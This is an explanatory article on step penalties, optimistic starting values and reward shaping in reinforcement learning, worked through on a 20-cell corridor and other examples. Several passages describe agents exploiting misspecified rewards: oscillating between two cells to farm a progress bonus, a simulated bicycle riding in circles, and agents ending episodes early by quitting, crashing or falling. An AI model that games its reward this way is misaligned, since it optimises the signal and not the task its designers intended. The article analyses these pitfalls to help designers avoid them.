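# Per-step penalties and reward shaping in reinforcement learning: speeding up learning without changing the best policy

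## Rewards, discounting and the problem of rare success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, the reward, from its environment, and it gradually shifts towards the behaviour that earns the most reward without being shown a correct action. Researchers use this method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and the large language models behind chatbots, and in every case someone has to write the rule that produces the reward.

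Rewarding only success defines the designer's goal exactly, but an untrained agent hardly ever succeeds, so for a long time it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add other rewards or penalties, usually a small penalty for every step or a small bonus for progress. The reward that defines the designer's goal is the task reward, and anything added to it to guide or speed up learning is a shaping term. Shaping terms often work, but some also change which behaviour receives the most reward, and the agent then becomes good at something other than the intended task.

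### A corridor of 20 cells

For example, an agent might start in cell 1 of a corridor of 20 cells, numbered from left to right. At each time step it moves one cell left or right. If it tries to move left from cell 1, it hits a wall and stays where it is. Its goal is the exit, which it reaches by moving right from cell 20.

The state is the cell the agent occupies, and the actions are the two moves. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every step. The task reward is +1 for the step through the exit and 0 for every other step. An episode is one run from the start until the agent stops. The standard formal model of such a problem, the Markov decision process, also requires that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

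### The return and the discount factor

An agent that looked only at its next reward would be useless here, since 19 of the 20 steps to the exit pay nothing. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over the episode, each weighted by the discount factor γ raised to the number of steps before it:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent walks straight to the exit, it receives the +1 on step 20, after 19 other steps, so at γ = 0.99 the return is 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.826. If it takes 40 steps, the return is 0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.676.

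| Steps to the exit | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.826 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 1 |

So at γ = 0.99, the 20 wasted steps reduce the return by about 18% even without a per-step penalty, while at γ = 1 they don't change it.

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return under a given reward and discount factor, so changing either can change which policies are optimal. In the corridor, going right in every cell is the only optimal policy at γ = 0.99, but many policies are optimal at γ = 1. Even the coin-tossing policy is optimal then, because it is certain to reach the exit eventually and its return will be 1.

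Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, offers a helpful way to read the number: a discount factor of γ amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step. At γ = 0.99 the agent plans as though it had something like 100 steps to live. (Murphy's own example gives 0.86 for a reward reached in 15 steps and 0.84 for one reached in 17. It applies the discount once more than the formula above does, a difference of convention that changes no ranking of policies.)

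### Q-values and how the agent updates them

Many learning methods keep a table of estimates called Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The corridor needs 40 Q-values, two for each cell. In larger problems, a neural network replaces the table. Once the estimates are right, the agent can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

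Q-learning, the simplest method of this family, corrects one entry after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The agent adds r to the discounted value of the best action in s′, then moves its old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum, where α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. If the step ended the task, there is no next action, so the maximum is 0.

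At γ = 0.99, the correct Q-value for going right is 1 in cell 20, 0.99 in cell 19, and so on down to 0.826 in cell 1. Going left in cell 1 wastes one step and has a value of 0.818. The two actions in the starting cell therefore differ in value by less than 0.01, and the agent has to estimate them accurately enough to tell which is better.

Murphy works through a smaller grid of the same kind with γ at its two extremes. With γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has a Q-value above zero. With γ = 1, every action in every state has the value 1, since the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. These values are correct but nearly useless, because they give the agent no reason to prefer moving right to moving left, and it could walk into the left-hand wall for ever.

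### Tasks that end and episodes that merely stop

Some tasks, such as regulating a chemical plant, have no natural end, so an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without bound. Discounting keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99. Researchers sometimes maximise the average reward per step instead.

The corridor's exit leads to a terminal state, where the task itself is over and no further reward can follow. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) sets out that, with γ = 1, the usual theory also assumes every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. "Always go left" breaks that assumption. This does no harm under the bare task reward, because the policy's return is 0, but with a penalty for every step its undiscounted return would fall without limit.

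A time limit stops an episode before the task has ended, but in a training log this can look identical to the task ending. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes both cases in the simulated walking robots that researchers use as standard tests. The task ends when the walker falls over, but the simulator also resets the walker after 1,000 steps, even though it might have kept walking.

The update rule has to treat a cut-off differently from a true ending. Suppose a trainer stops each corridor episode after 100 steps, and step 100 takes the agent from cell 19 to cell 20, one move from the exit. The correct value for that step is 0.99. If the program records the cut-off as a terminal state, the maximum in the formula becomes 0 and the update treats a good move as worthless. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) calls this a common mistake and recommends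 keeping the estimated value of the last state whenever the limit exists only for training.

Sometimes, though, the deadline is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues give a toy example in which the agent can wait without penalty or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn to do this. In such a task, the deadline should be treated as a true end of the episode, and the state should include the remaining time.

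### Why rare success stalls learning

The corridor's task reward is a sparse reward: it is the same at almost every step and differs only at a rare event. Suppose that every Q-value starts at 0, which is a common choice. The agent takes a step, receives 0, and finds that the best action in the next cell has the value 0. The formula then corrects 0 towards 0. Nothing changes, and nothing will change, however many steps the agent takes, until it first goes through the exit. With every action tied, it chooses at random. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, describe the same behaviour: an agent with zero starting values and a reward only at the goal explores at random until it meets the goal by accident. (This assumes that the program breaks ties at random. One that always takes the first action on its list, if that action happens to be "left", will spend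 most of its time against the wall.)

An agent that starts in cell 1 and chooses each move by coin toss takes an average of 20 × 21 = 420 steps to reach the goal, against 20 for the direct walk. That is slow but bearable. A time limit makes it much worse, because every reset erases the agent's progress.

| Time limit per episode | Chance that a coin-tosser reaches the exit |
|---|---|
| 100 steps | about 1 in 12 |
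| 40 steps | about 1 in 470 |
| 20 steps | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The layout of the task matters just as much. If every step to the left sent the agent back to cell 1, it would need 20 consecutive steps to the right, and the average wait would be 2,097,150 steps. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) likewise shows that, for a chain with a single reward at its end, the number of episodes before the first success grows exponentially with the chain's length. The corridor is a mild case because a wrong step moves the agent back only one cell.

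Even the first success teaches the agent very little. With α = 0.5, the value of going right in cell 20 rises from 0 to 0.5, and the other 39 entries stay at 0. If the agent then walks straight to the exit again, the value of going right in cell 19 rises to about 0.25. On direct walks the effect moves back one cell per episode, so no value in cell 1 changes until the 20th success. Methods that update several past steps at once shorten this delay, but the agent still has to reach the exit once before they can help.

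Methods that keep no table can stall in the same way. Language models are commonly trained by letting them attempt a problem several times and reinforcing the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt scores 0, none is above average and the update is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports such a case with a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair real software bugs. When the run stopped at step 146, the average reward was about 0.18, slightly lower than at step 16, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Training was stable, but the model wasn't learning to fix bugs. Besides the sparse rewards, there were only about 280 problems to train on, and a single reward at the end of an attempt could not show which of its roughly ten commands had mattered.

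Whether a success-only reward is too sparse depends on both the agent and the task. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise was enough to train a video model on mazes, which it already solved fairly often. The same kind of reward gave little useful signal on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and FlowFree (a dot-connecting puzzle), which the model almost never solved at first. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern mathematically: when the agent's behaviour ends far from the target, the learning signal from a sparse reward is exponentially small. A designer can roughly gauge the problem by running the agent before training and counting its successes.

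### Two additions and two questions

The simplest shaping term is the step penalty, a positive constant c subtracted from the reward at every time step. With c = 0.01 and γ = 1, the direct walk through the corridor returns 0.8 and the 40-step walk returns 0.6. Without the penalty, both return 1. Step penalties are common. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) lists a constant negative reward until success as one of the two typical ways to write a goal task; the other is a reward only at the goal.

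A step penalty leaves the reward sparse, since the reward is still the same at almost every step. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a reward of −1 per step and +100 on reaching a target orientation as "sparse". But with the penalty, the Q-values change while the agent searches, and Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that this can make an otherwise intractable search tractable.

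The other usual addition is a progress reward, which pays the agent for getting closer to the goal. In the diffractometry work, a reward that depended on the direction and size of each move led to faster learning than the −1 scheme, though both performed equally well by the end of training. *AlphaCNOT* (2026), a system that looks for short quantum circuits, has to turn a matrix of zeros and ones into the identity matrix. An untrained model would never manage that, so a success-only reward would stay constant. *AlphaCNOT* instead bases the reward on the number of entries that are still wrong. Once the model can solve the problem, *AlphaCNOT* trains it further on the plain success reward, which gave better results than the progress reward alone.

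That extra phase hints at why a designer has to check separately whether a shaping term helps the agent learn and whether it changes which policy is optimal. Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, and found 5,000 under which the intended policy was optimal. They then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps with each. All 5,000 led to the same policy in the end, but the number of correct choices the agent made along the way varied widely.

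The opposite failure is an agent that quickly learns the wrong behaviour. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that a distance-based reward may bias the agent towards suboptimal strategies. In the classic example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. Klassen recounts that it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

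In the corridor, a small reward for moving right is enough to change the optimal policy. Suppose the agent receives 0.1 for every step to the right and nothing for a step to the left, in addition to the +1 at the exit. At γ = 0.99, walking straight to the exit returns 2.65. The optimal policy is instead to walk to cell 20 and then step back and forth between cells 19 and 20 forever, which returns 5.85.

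## Deciding whether a step penalty will help the agent learn

A step penalty helps the agent explore, even though it is the same for every action. In the corridor, the agent loses 0.01 whether it steps towards the exit or away from it. The penalty lowers the Q-value of every action the agent tries, while untried actions keep their starting value, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value will turn to those next.

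### A Q-table that starts at zero

For example, suppose an agent leaves a three-cell corridor by moving right from cell 3. Every Q-value starts at 0 and the step penalty c is 0.01. To keep the numbers round, γ and α are both 1, so each update replaces the old Q-value with the reward plus the highest Q-value in the next cell. The agent always takes the action with the higher Q-value, and if the two are equal, it goes left, away from the exit.

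| Step | Cell | Values there (left, right) | Move | New value of that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | left, into the wall | −0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.01, 0 | right | −0.01 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 0 | left | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.01, −0.01 | left, into the wall | −0.02 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.02, −0.01 | right | −0.01 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.02, 0 | right | −0.01 |
| 7 | 3 | 0, 0 | left | −0.02 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.02, −0.01 | right | −0.01 |
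| 9 | 3 | −0.02, 0 | right, through the exit | 0.99 |

In step 1 the agent walks into the wall, and the value of going left falls to −0.01. Going right still has the value 0, so the agent goes right next. In step 3 it returns to cell 1, where both values are already −0.01, so the value of that move falls to −0.02. The values of moves back to explored cells fall further than those of moves to new cells, which pushes the agent towards new cells.

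With the task reward alone, the same agent would move into the wall at every tie and never leave cell 1. If it broke ties at random, it would get out in 12 steps on average, which is hardly worse than nine. The difference is much larger in the 20-cell corridor, especially in the harsher version where every step left returns the agent to cell 1.

| Corridor of 20 cells | Coin-tossing without a penalty, average steps | With a step penalty |
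|---|---|---|
| A wrong step costs one cell | 420 | 60, if every tie goes left |
| A wrong step leads back to cell 1 | 2,097,150 | at most 651, however ties fall |

The search can last at most 651 steps because the Q-values can only fall so far. With γ = 1, no value drops below −c times the fewest steps the agent needs to get out if it starts with that action. In the harsher corridor, the 40 values can therefore fall by at most 630 penalties in total. Over the whole search, they fall by at least one penalty for each step that isn't a bump against the wall in cell 1, and there can be at most 21 such bumps.

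The size of c doesn't affect this search. Until the agent first gets out, every value in the table is proportional to c, so doubling the penalty doubles them all without changing their order.

### Koenig and Simmons's result

Steven Whitehead showed in 1991 that Q-learning with zero starting values and a reward only at the goal can turn into a random walk, which in some problems takes exponentially many steps. Koenig (1997) recounts in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that this seemed to limit the usefulness of reinforcement learning, even though experimenters were reporting good results. Sebastian Thrun avoided the problem by having the agent also count its visits. Koenig and Simmons (1993) then showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that changing the reward or the starting values is enough, without counting visits.

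Koenig gives bounds on the average number of steps before the agent first reaches the goal, in terms of the number of states, n. With zero starting values and a reward of 1 at the goal, this average can grow at least exponentially with n. With a reward of −1 for every action, it never exceeds a constant times n³, with or without discounting.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also recognise its current state, use a learning rate of 1 and always take the action with the highest value. The bound covers only the first arrival at the goal, and learning the shortest route takes longer.

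The n³ bound comes from the same kind of count as the 651 above. If no two actions in a state have the same result, there are at most about n² pairs of state and action, and each pair's value can fall by at most about n penalties. When the number of actions per state is fixed, the bound shrinks to that number times n², the form Sowerby and colleagues use. Doubling the length of a corridor with two actions per cell then multiplies the bound by about four, whereas adding just one cell to the harsher corridor doubles the length of the random walk.

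A cleverer search could not do much better in the worst case. *Exploration with and without a Map*, by Koenig and Simmons, describes a chain of n states in which every state has one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. Whatever search method it uses, an agent that starts without knowing what the actions do may try all the backward actions first, and can then need n³/6 − n/6 steps, or 1,330 steps for 20 states. On other problems, remembering a map helps a lot. The paper describes one with 101 states where penalised Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version with a map never needs more than 3,974.

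A more serious gap in the proof is that it doesn't cover actions with random outcomes. If an action sometimes fails, a run of bad luck can make the agent underestimate its value. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may then avoid that action and never correct the mistake. Koenig hoped the deterministic results would be a guide to such problems but left the analysis open. *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* lists a polynomial bound that Kearns and Singh proved for a class of random problems in 1998. In practice, designers usually make the agent take an occasional random action so that no estimate stays wrong permanently.

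### Starting values that are too high

Koenig and Simmons's other remedy keeps the reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with γ below 1, but starts every Q-value at 1, which researchers call an optimistic starting value. No policy can earn a return above 1, so every untried action has the highest value possible. At γ = 0.99, walking into the wall in cell 1 lowers the value of going left from 1 to 0.99, so the agent then goes right. Koenig proves the same n³ bound for optimistic starting values.

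Whether a step penalty helps depends on how the reward for an ordinary step compares with the starting Q-value. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) states that the first update lowers a Q-value if the reward is less than (1 − γ) times the starting value, and raises it if the reward is more. At γ = 0.95, the threshold is 0.05 times the starting value.

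| Reward per ordinary step | Starting Q-value | First update | Next time in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no change | the agent chooses at random |
| −1 | 0 | down | it tries another action |
| 0 | +1 | down | it tries another action |
| 0 | −1 | up | it repeats its first choice |
| −1 | −20 | no change | it chooses at random |

A step penalty does not help exploration by itself; the effect depends on the starting values. With starting values of −20, it would be as useless for exploration as a goal reward with starting values of 0, and with even lower ones the agent would keep repeating whatever it happened to try first.

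Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) generalize this in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, showing that a constant penalty is equivalent to higher initial Q-values. An agent that is penalized by c at every step forever loses a discounted total of c/(1 − γ). Subtracting c from every reward lowers all the correct Q-values by that amount, so a table that still contains zeros is now too high by the same amount. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the difference is 1. Until the first success, an agent with this penalty and a table of zeros makes the same moves as an agent with no penalty and a table of ones.

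They also write that such a shift leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Müller and Kudenko point out that this is wrong if an episode can end. The penalties stop when the episode does, so ending early may become more valuable. Higher starting values don't have this side effect, because they disappear as the agent learns.

### What changes with a neural network

When an agent keeps its value estimates in a table, giving it an optimistic start takes one line of code that fills in ones instead of zeros. A neural network has no entries to fill in, and its first outputs come from random weights. Every update for a state the agent has visited also changes the outputs for states it hasn't, so an optimistic start can wear off before the agent uses it. Changing the reward is much easier, and Sun and colleagues argue that it has the same effect on a network as starting with different values.

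In experiments with ten runs per setting, subtracting 0.5 from every reward improved the performance of a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table) on four small navigation tasks and on Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Adding a positive constant had the opposite effect and made the agent favor actions it had already tried. That was useful for learning from a fixed set of recorded data, where the agent can't try new actions.

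They also found that a popular exploration method, which gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar situations, can backfire. In its usual form, the bonus is always positive, and adding it to a deep Q-network made exploration worse than using no bonus. The bonus helped once they shifted it below zero.

Sun and colleagues have no theory for choosing the constant. But a penalty is equivalent to a shift in the agent's starting values, so the size of that shift can be compared with the outputs of an untrained network. Müller and Kudenko sampled such outputs on two standard tasks and found that most lay between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.01 shifts the starting values by 1, which is no larger than this random variation, while a penalty of 1 shifts them by 100. A penalty large enough for an agent that stores its values in a table may therefore do little for one that uses a network.

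### Telling good actions from bad ones

After the agent first finds the goal, it still has to learn which action is best in each state. This is easier when the actions' values are far apart. The difference in value between the best and second-best actions is called the action gap. Sowerby and colleagues calculated it for a chain of 60 states with the goal at the far end and γ = 0.95.

| Reward | Action gap |
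|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, 0 elsewhere | 0.0024 |
| 0 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0485 |
| +1 at the goal, −1 elsewhere | 0.0509 |

They predicted from these figures that the two rewards with a penalty would do about equally well and that both would beat the plain goal reward. The results of Q-learning on the chain matched this prediction, and they advise penalising steps.

The advice is sound for an agent that starts from zero, but the gaps partly reflect the size of the rewards. The reward in the second row is the one in the first row minus 1 at every step. If the agent reaches the goal in T steps, the first reward returns γ^(T−1) and the second returns 20γ^(T−1) − 20, because 1/(1 − γ) is 20, so all differences between policies are 20 times as large. A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gap of 0.0485, although Sowerby and colleagues only considered rewards between −1 and 1. A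 penalty of 0.05 instead of 1 would reduce the gap to 0.0024. A larger goal reward would still not help the agent find the goal for the first time.

### Recent experiments

In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) trained a deep Q-network on a version of Mountain Car with a deeper valley, so that the car rarely gets out by accident. During training, they sent the car back to its starting point at random moments. With a reward of +1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, moderately frequent resets helped the agent find the goal more often and learn faster. With −1 per step and 0 at the goal, resets made almost no difference, and very frequent ones did slight harm. They conclude that, under the penalty, finding the goal was no longer the main difficulty.

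With 2,048 runs for every reset rate, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the experiment doesn't show how much faster the penalised agent learned, because the settings were tuned separately for each reward, and the learning rate for the penalty was 40 times as high. In the standard, shallower valley, resets didn't help under either reward, because the agent reliably found the goal without them.

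Müller and Kudenko had more trouble with Mountain Car. They also used −1 per step, but cut each episode off after 200 steps. Only two of the reward schemes they compared solved the task reliably, and both added a bonus based on the car's speed. They also compared 0/+1 with −1 per step on a grid, adding a potential-based term to each to guide the agent to the goal. When that term didn't suit the starting values, the agents with the 0/+1 reward made no progress in 250,000 steps, while some of those with −1 began to improve towards the end. This result is tentative because there were only five runs per setting.

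None of these experiments compares the step penalty with a reward for getting closer. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, did so on Reacher, in which a simulated arm with two joints has to move its fingertip to a target. They trained agents in three ways, with 30 runs each:

- The guiding reward was minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it, for 1,000 steps.
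- The contact reward was +1 inside the target and 0 outside it, also for 1,000 steps.
- The minimum-time reward was −1 per step until the fingertip came almost to rest on the target, which ended the episode.

The agents with the guiding reward learned fastest. Those with −1 per step learned more slowly and less evenly but ended up with better policies. In tests of 500 episodes per policy, they reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and about twice as fast on the hard one, which has a smaller target. They also stayed on the target longer. Even when scored by the guiding reward, they matched the agents trained on it in the easy version and beat them in the hard one.

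That result is striking, but it can't be attributed to the −1 alone, because the three versions also differed in when an episode ended, and only the minimum-time agents had to come to rest to finish. When Vasan and colleagues again compared −1 per step with a guiding reward, this time on two real robot arms, the advantage in speed was only marginal.

### When the agent hardly ever reaches the goal

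The penalty gives the agent a record of where it has been but no information about where the goal is, so the agent has to search the whole state space. This works only if the state space is small enough. The n³ bound is low enough to be useful for a few dozen states, but a robot arm with six joints and 100 distinguishable positions per joint has 10¹² configurations. A neural network treats similar configurations alike, which reduces the search by an unknown amount, but the proof of the bound no longer applies.

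This is why *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* can describe the −1/0 reward as giving minimal signal while success is rare. This is consistent with Koenig and Simmons, whose agents learn nothing from the penalties alone except to stop repeating themselves.

Methods that compare whole attempts don't get that benefit. If all of a language model's attempts at a problem fail at a 100-step limit, each loses the same 100c, so the update is still zero.

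To judge whether a step penalty will help, Vasan and colleagues let the agent act at random for 20,000 steps before training and count how often it reaches the goal. Across several simulated tasks and time limits, agents learned better when this count was higher, and they settled on ten as the minimum. That minimum depends on their set-up, in which the learner keeps its last 100,000 steps in memory and draws 256 of them for each update. At ten hits per 20,000 steps, about one update in eight includes a success. A learner with a smaller memory or smaller batches might need more hits.

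They then tried the test on four real robots that learned from camera images with a reward of −1 per step. At the time limits they chose, the untrained robots averaged 11 to 19 hits. All four learned their tasks in 60,000 to 160,000 steps. The slowest, a small wheeled robot looking for its charger, took about 4.4 hours of robot time, not counting resets and charging. The time limit affects the count. One arm averaged 13 hits when each attempt lasted up to 6 seconds and 7.8 when it lasted up to 30, presumably because it spent the extra time stuck in useless positions.

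The starting success rate also mattered for the video model in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*. Over 1,000 training steps with the success-only reward, its success rate rose from 66.1% to 72.9% on mazes, but only from 2.4% to 2.5% on FlowFree. A step penalty might not have helped on FlowFree, since a model that almost never succeeds needs a reward that scores failures higher when they come closer to success.

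### Choosing between a penalty, higher starting values and a progress reward

A natural first check is how often an untrained agent reaches the goal by acting randomly. If it does so often, as in the shallow version of Mountain Car, it doesn't need help with exploration. A step penalty may still be right if the designer wants the task done quickly, but then it is part of the task reward.

If the Q-values are in a table, raising their starting values is a better choice than adding a step penalty. It produces the same systematic search without changing the reward, so the optimal policy stays the same. The starting values should be at least as high as the best possible return, which is 1 if the only reward is a 1 at the goal. This doesn't work with γ = 1 and no penalty, because updates leave the values at 1.

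A step penalty is worth trying first if the agent uses a neural network and reaches the goal at least ten or so times in 20,000 steps. It needs no knowledge of the task, and in Vasan and colleagues' simulations it produced better policies than a hand-made distance reward. However, it requires checking how episodes can end. The penalty encourages the agent to reach the goal if that is the only way to end the episode, but if the agent can also end it by crashing or giving up, a large enough penalty encourages that too.

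If there are fewer hits than that, changing the time limit or enlarging the target at first may raise the count, and both take less work than designing a new reward. If they don't raise it, the agent needs a progress reward, preferably in the potential-based form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. More feedback doesn't always help, though. On the 60-state chain, Sowerby and colleagues gave the agent −0.7 instead of −1 at every third state, and it learned more slowly than with just a penalty and a goal reward. Rewards that rose towards the goal made it learn faster, and a reward that differed in every state but had an action gap close to zero did much worse.

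## Calculating what a step penalty does to the optimal policy

A step penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step, so it can change the ranking of two policies only if their episodes differ in length.

### A penalty per step is a bonus for ending

Suppose an episode lasts T steps and each of them, including the last, costs c. The first charge counts in full, the second counts γ times as much, and so on, so over the episode the penalty subtracts

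c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

Multiplying this out splits it into two parts:

return with the penalty = return without it − c/(1 − γ) + γ^T · c/(1 − γ)

The first part, c/(1 − γ), is the total discounted penalty an agent would receive if the episode never ended. It is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which policy is best. The second part depends on T and equals the value at the start of a reward of c/(1 − γ) received just after the last step. A step penalty therefore ranks policies exactly as a bonus for ending the episode would. A reward on the last step has weight γ^(T−1), so the equivalent bonus on that step is γc/(1 − γ).

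| γ | Cost of paying c = 0.01 for ever | Equivalent bonus on the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 9.99 |

A penalty of one hundredth looks small next to a goal reward of 1, but at γ = 0.99 it amounts to a second goal reward, and at γ = 0.999 to about ten. (If the program doesn't charge for the last step, the bonus is the slightly larger number in the middle column.)

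We can check this on the 20-cell corridor with γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01. The direct walk earns 0.826 and incurs 0.182 in penalties, which leaves 0.644. In the other calculation, the last step has a reward of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, which is worth 1.644 at the start, and subtracting the constant 1 also leaves 0.644.

The bonus is so large because ending the episode spares the agent all future penalties. Discounting at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% chance that the process stops after each step, so an agent that carries on can expect 99 more penalties. At 0.01 each, they total the 0.99 shown in the table.

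A third way to get the same ranking as a step penalty of c is to raise the value of a terminal state from 0 to c/(1 − γ). Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, tune the terminal value because changing it can reverse which of two episodes has the higher discounted return. Adding a step penalty can therefore cause the same reversal, perhaps unintentionally.

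At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, but the sum is then simply cT.

### Tasks in which the penalty changes nothing

If a task never ends, a penalty of c per step lowers every policy's return by c/(1 − γ), so the optimal policy stays the same whatever the size of c. The optimal policy also stays the same if every episode lasts exactly 200 steps, or if episode length is random but the agent can't influence it.

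The effect of a step penalty is less clear in tasks that restart automatically. In ordinary training, an episode's penalties stop at the goal, even if the program then starts a new episode. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) also analyses a robot that jumps back to the start whenever it reaches the goal and tries to minimise its average penalty per step over an endless run. This robot's penalties never stop, so if every step has a penalty of 1 and the goal gives no reward, its average penalty is 1 whatever it does, and it has no reason to look for the goal.

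Such a robot needs a goal bonus, and Georgiev and colleagues show that the bonus can be too small or too large when steps carry different penalties. Suppose one route to the goal takes 10 steps with a total penalty of 10, another takes 8 steps with a total penalty of 12, and the robot can also circle at a penalty of 0.1 per step. The robot circles if the bonus is below 9. If the bonus is above 20, it takes the 8-step route despite the larger penalty, because the shorter route lets it collect the bonus more often.

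### One goal and no other rewards

If γ is below 1 and the episode can end only at the goal, policies rank in the same order under a reward of −1 per step as under a reward of +1 at the goal, as on the 60-state chain. At γ = 0.99, the return under −1 per step is always 99 times the return under +1 at the goal, minus 100.

| Steps to the goal | Return with +1 at the goal | Return with −1 per step |
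|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.826 | −18.2 |
| 40 | 0.676 | −33.1 |
| never | 0 | −100 |

The same relation holds for averages, so the two rewards also rank policies with random outcomes in the same order. In such a task, a designer can make the penalty as large as they like without changing which policy is best, and the choice between the two rewards affects only how fast the agent learns.

At γ = 1, the optimal policies with and without the step penalty differ, because only the penalty favors the shorter walk. The penalty totals −20 for the direct walk and −40 for the longer one.

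*The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) compares the same two rewards for robots that work near traps such as staircases, where reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly. Suppose a robot can take either a safe 20-step route or a 10-step route with a 5% chance of falling down the stairs and getting stuck there forever.

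| Reward | Short route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| +1 at the goal, γ = 0.99 | 0.868 | 0.826 |
| −1 per step, γ = 0.99 | −14.1 | −18.2 |
| +1 at the goal, γ = 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| −1 per step, γ = 1 | −∞ | −20 |

In this example, both rewards favour the stairs when γ is below about 0.995 and the safe route when it is higher, including when there is no discounting (γ = 1). A designer who wants the robot to arrive for certain therefore has to adjust the discount factor, because swapping one reward for the other doesn't change the optimal route.

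The table assumes that the episode continues while the robot lies at the bottom of the stairs. If the simulator instead ends the episode when the robot falls, say on step 5, the last row changes. A fall then gives a return of −5 and a successful trip by the short route gives −10, so the short route returns −9.75 on average, and the robot gets a higher return by falling than by arriving.

The equivalence also depends on every step having the same penalty. Georgiev and colleagues give an example with six cells, numbered 0 to 5, in which a step from cell x has a penalty of x + 1 and the goal is cell 5. The robot can walk from cell 0 to the goal, for a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, or push against the wall in cell 0 forever, for a penalty of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total penalty for pushing is infinite. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is 10, while the total for walking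 is 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay in cell 0. The robot starts walking only if the discount factor is above about 0.916.

They conclude that discounting is dangerous in robotics and that designers should minimize real quantities such as time or energy. Their example shows why penalties that vary from place to place need care. A constant penalty can't cause this problem, because no policy can lose more than c at every step forever.

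### A second exit

A step penalty can distort the task once there is another way to end the episode. Suppose γ = 0.99, the goal pays +1 and is 20 steps away, and a second exit, which pays 0, is 2 steps away. The returns are:

- goal: 0.99¹⁹ − c(1 − 0.99²⁰)/0.01 = 0.826 − 18.21c
- exit: 0 − c(1 − 0.99²)/0.01 = −1.99c

By quitting, the agent gives up 0.826 and saves 16.22c. Quitting is therefore optimal once c exceeds 0.826/16.22 ≈ 0.051.

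If the exit gives a reward of −1 on the second step, that reward is worth −0.99 at the start. The agent now gives up 0.826 + 0.99 = 1.816 by taking the exit, so it does so only once c exceeds 1.816/16.22 ≈ 0.112. Making the exit clearly bad only about doubles the step penalty at which the agent abandons the goal.

For any two policies, the critical penalty is the task return the agent would give up by switching to the faster one, divided by the number of discounted steps it would save. Steps are discounted like rewards, so an episode of T steps counts as (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, 20 steps count as 18.21 and 2 steps count as 1.99.

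| Reward at the near exit | The agent quits once c exceeds |
|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0.002 |
| +0.5 | 0.020 |
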